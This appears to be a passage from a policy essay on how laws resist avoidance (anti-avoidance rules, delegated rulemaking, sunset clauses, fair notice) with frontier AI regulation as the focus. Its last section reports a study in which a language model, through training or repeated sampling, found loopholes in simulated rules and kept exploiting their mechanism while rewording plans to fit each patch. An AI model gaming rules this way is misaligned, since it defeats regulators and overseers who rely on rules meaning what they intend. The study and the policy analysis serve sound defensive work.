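Tax law has a stronger tool, the general anti-avoidance rule. Britain's 2013 rule lets the tax authority cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The authority must first get the opinion of an independent panel. The United States put a similar doctrine into its tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it other than saving federal income tax.

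An AI law could let a regulator add together the training compute of two subsidiaries if the company had no substantial reason to divide the work except to stay below a threshold. This would deter the crudest avoision. But motives are hard to prove when the same choice also saves money, as using less compute usually does. The remedy would also be weaker than in tax law, where the authority can collect the missing tax with interest, because a safety regulator can't go back and test a model before its release. The rule would also burden honest companies, which would want legal advice or official clearance for ordinary engineering decisions.

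A catch-all definition is meant to cover variants in advance. After chemists began altering banned drugs slightly to make legal ones, Congress passed a law in 1986 that covers substances "substantially similar" to certain banned drugs if the seller intends people to consume them. Experts can disagree about whether two molecules are similar enough, so a seller may not know until trial whether the law covers a product. Some sellers labelled their products "not for human consumption" to avoid the law. Under a law covering any AI model "as dangerous as" a frontier model, a small developer might have to know the abilities of its competitors' models to tell whether the law covered its own.

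Delegated rulemaking gives fairer notice. The legislature sets the aim and lets an agency rewrite the details, so companies can read the new rule before they have to obey it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold this way unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and the US Commerce Department amended its chip limits without waiting for Congress. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53. But companies can't rely on any one threshold for long under delegation. The agency may also be easier to lobby than a legislature, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the power the legislature gave it.

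A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. If a rule is extended to new cases under such a clause, companies know when the extension will end but not what will replace it, so they may put off expensive changes in the hope that nothing will. A useful rule can also lapse by accident, as the American programme for protecting chemical plants from terrorists did in July 2023 when Congress did not renew it in time.

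Crootof and Ard find no design that is best for every law. Rules that don't name a technology last longer but are less clear, and rules that are hard to amend are more likely to become obsolete. For frontier AI, delegation with a sunset clause on each extension seems the best match for the six steps, because it produces a written rule and forces someone to reconsider it. An anti-avoidance clause could then catch any remaining schemes whose only purpose is to avoid the rule.

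### Why punishment needs clearer words

Courts are much less willing to stretch a law when someone faces punishment. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane between states. The statute covered cars, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, and stealing one does the same kind of harm as stealing a car. But Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people deserve fair warning "in language that the common world will understand", and that "vehicle" suggested something that moves on land.

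European human rights law forbids courts from using analogy to extend a criminal offence to the defendant's disadvantage. SB 53's fines are civil, so the strictest version of this principle doesn't apply to them, but companies are still entitled to fair notice of what the law requires. In 2012 the US Supreme Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's orders against two television networks, including a fine of about $1.24 million, because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts.

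Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by separating the duty from the penalty. If a statute allowed it, the state could order a developer to file a report on its internal agent and fine the company only if it ignored the order. The state could then extend the rule to new cases that fit its aim without punishing anyone for failing to predict the extension. But every company could still use each gap once without penalty, which may be unacceptable if the first use could cause a catastrophe. For such dangers, legislators need to write the broad duty before the case arises.

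### When AI searches for the loopholes

All these tools depend on people finding loopholes slowly enough for someone to respond. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find loopholes as a by-product of ordinary training. The researchers built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules, a role to play and a way of scoring results. For 32 settings, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half in realistic institutions and half in invented worlds.

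The model, a fairly small one called Qwen3-30B-A3B, proposed plans in plain language. A second model simulated each plan's consequences and scored the plan, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring plans more likely. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system wrote a patch, a sentence forbidding the trick, and added it to the rules for the next round.

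In the settings based on real regulations, the model found the loopholes that had prompted 61.25% of the removed amendments. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the patches appeared in roughly historical order. The first matched a 2003 reform, a later one matched a 2013 court ruling, and others resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

Training explains only part of the result. The same model found 53.75% of the loopholes without further training when the researchers simply collected a large number of its answers. In the invented worlds, this simpler method found 61%, compared with 52% for training. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. Memory is a less complete explanation for the results in the invented worlds, but those worlds were designed to contain loopholes, and real laws aren't guaranteed to contain any.

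The patching results matter more for lawmakers. Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds instead of 10, and the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Many patches banned the visible form of a trick but not its mechanism, so the model kept the mechanism and described it in words that fitted the patch. Making penalties up to 20 times heavier delayed the first discovery but hardly changed the total number of loopholes the model found. This is not so surprising, since a plan that stays within the rules may never incur the penalty.

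The experiment supports the view that repairing laws by rewording them will always fall behind, but only for narrow patches. In one respect the setup favoured the regulator, who could amend the rules after every round. The plans' scores peaked early and many of the later loopholes scored poorly, so a growing number of loopholes doesn't mean growing harm. A language model wrote the patches, and the simulation had no judge who could look past the wording, no anti-avoidance rule and no human drafter to look for what the loopholes had in common. Liu and colleagues caution that their results don't rule out an effective defence.

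Simple arithmetic can help estimate when faster discovery would matter most. Suppose a company starts looking for a new loophole as soon as the government closes the last one.

| Time to find a loophole | Time to close it | Share of time a loophole is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 92% |
| 1 day | 12 months | 99.7% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 50% |
| 1 day | 1 month | 97% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 33% |

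The first row is close to what happened with Nvidia's A800, where a faster search for loopholes would hardly have made the outcome worse. AI does more damage when the regulator is quick, because it removes most of the benefit of amending the rules within a month. The last row shows that a slow regulator can still keep loopholes closed most of the time if each repair is broad enough that the next loophole takes two years to find. To be that broad, a repair has to address the feature that causes the harm, as in the second step of the procedure, rather than the latest workaround.

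Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators run the same search before a rule takes effect, with human experts checking every result. If the search found six of a law's ten loopholes, the drafters could close those six, and many of the loopholes a company found with a similar model would probably already be closed. Whoever had the better model would find the remaining four first. In most industries that could well be the government, if it chose to pay for one. In frontier AI, however, the regulated companies build the best models and keep some for their own use.
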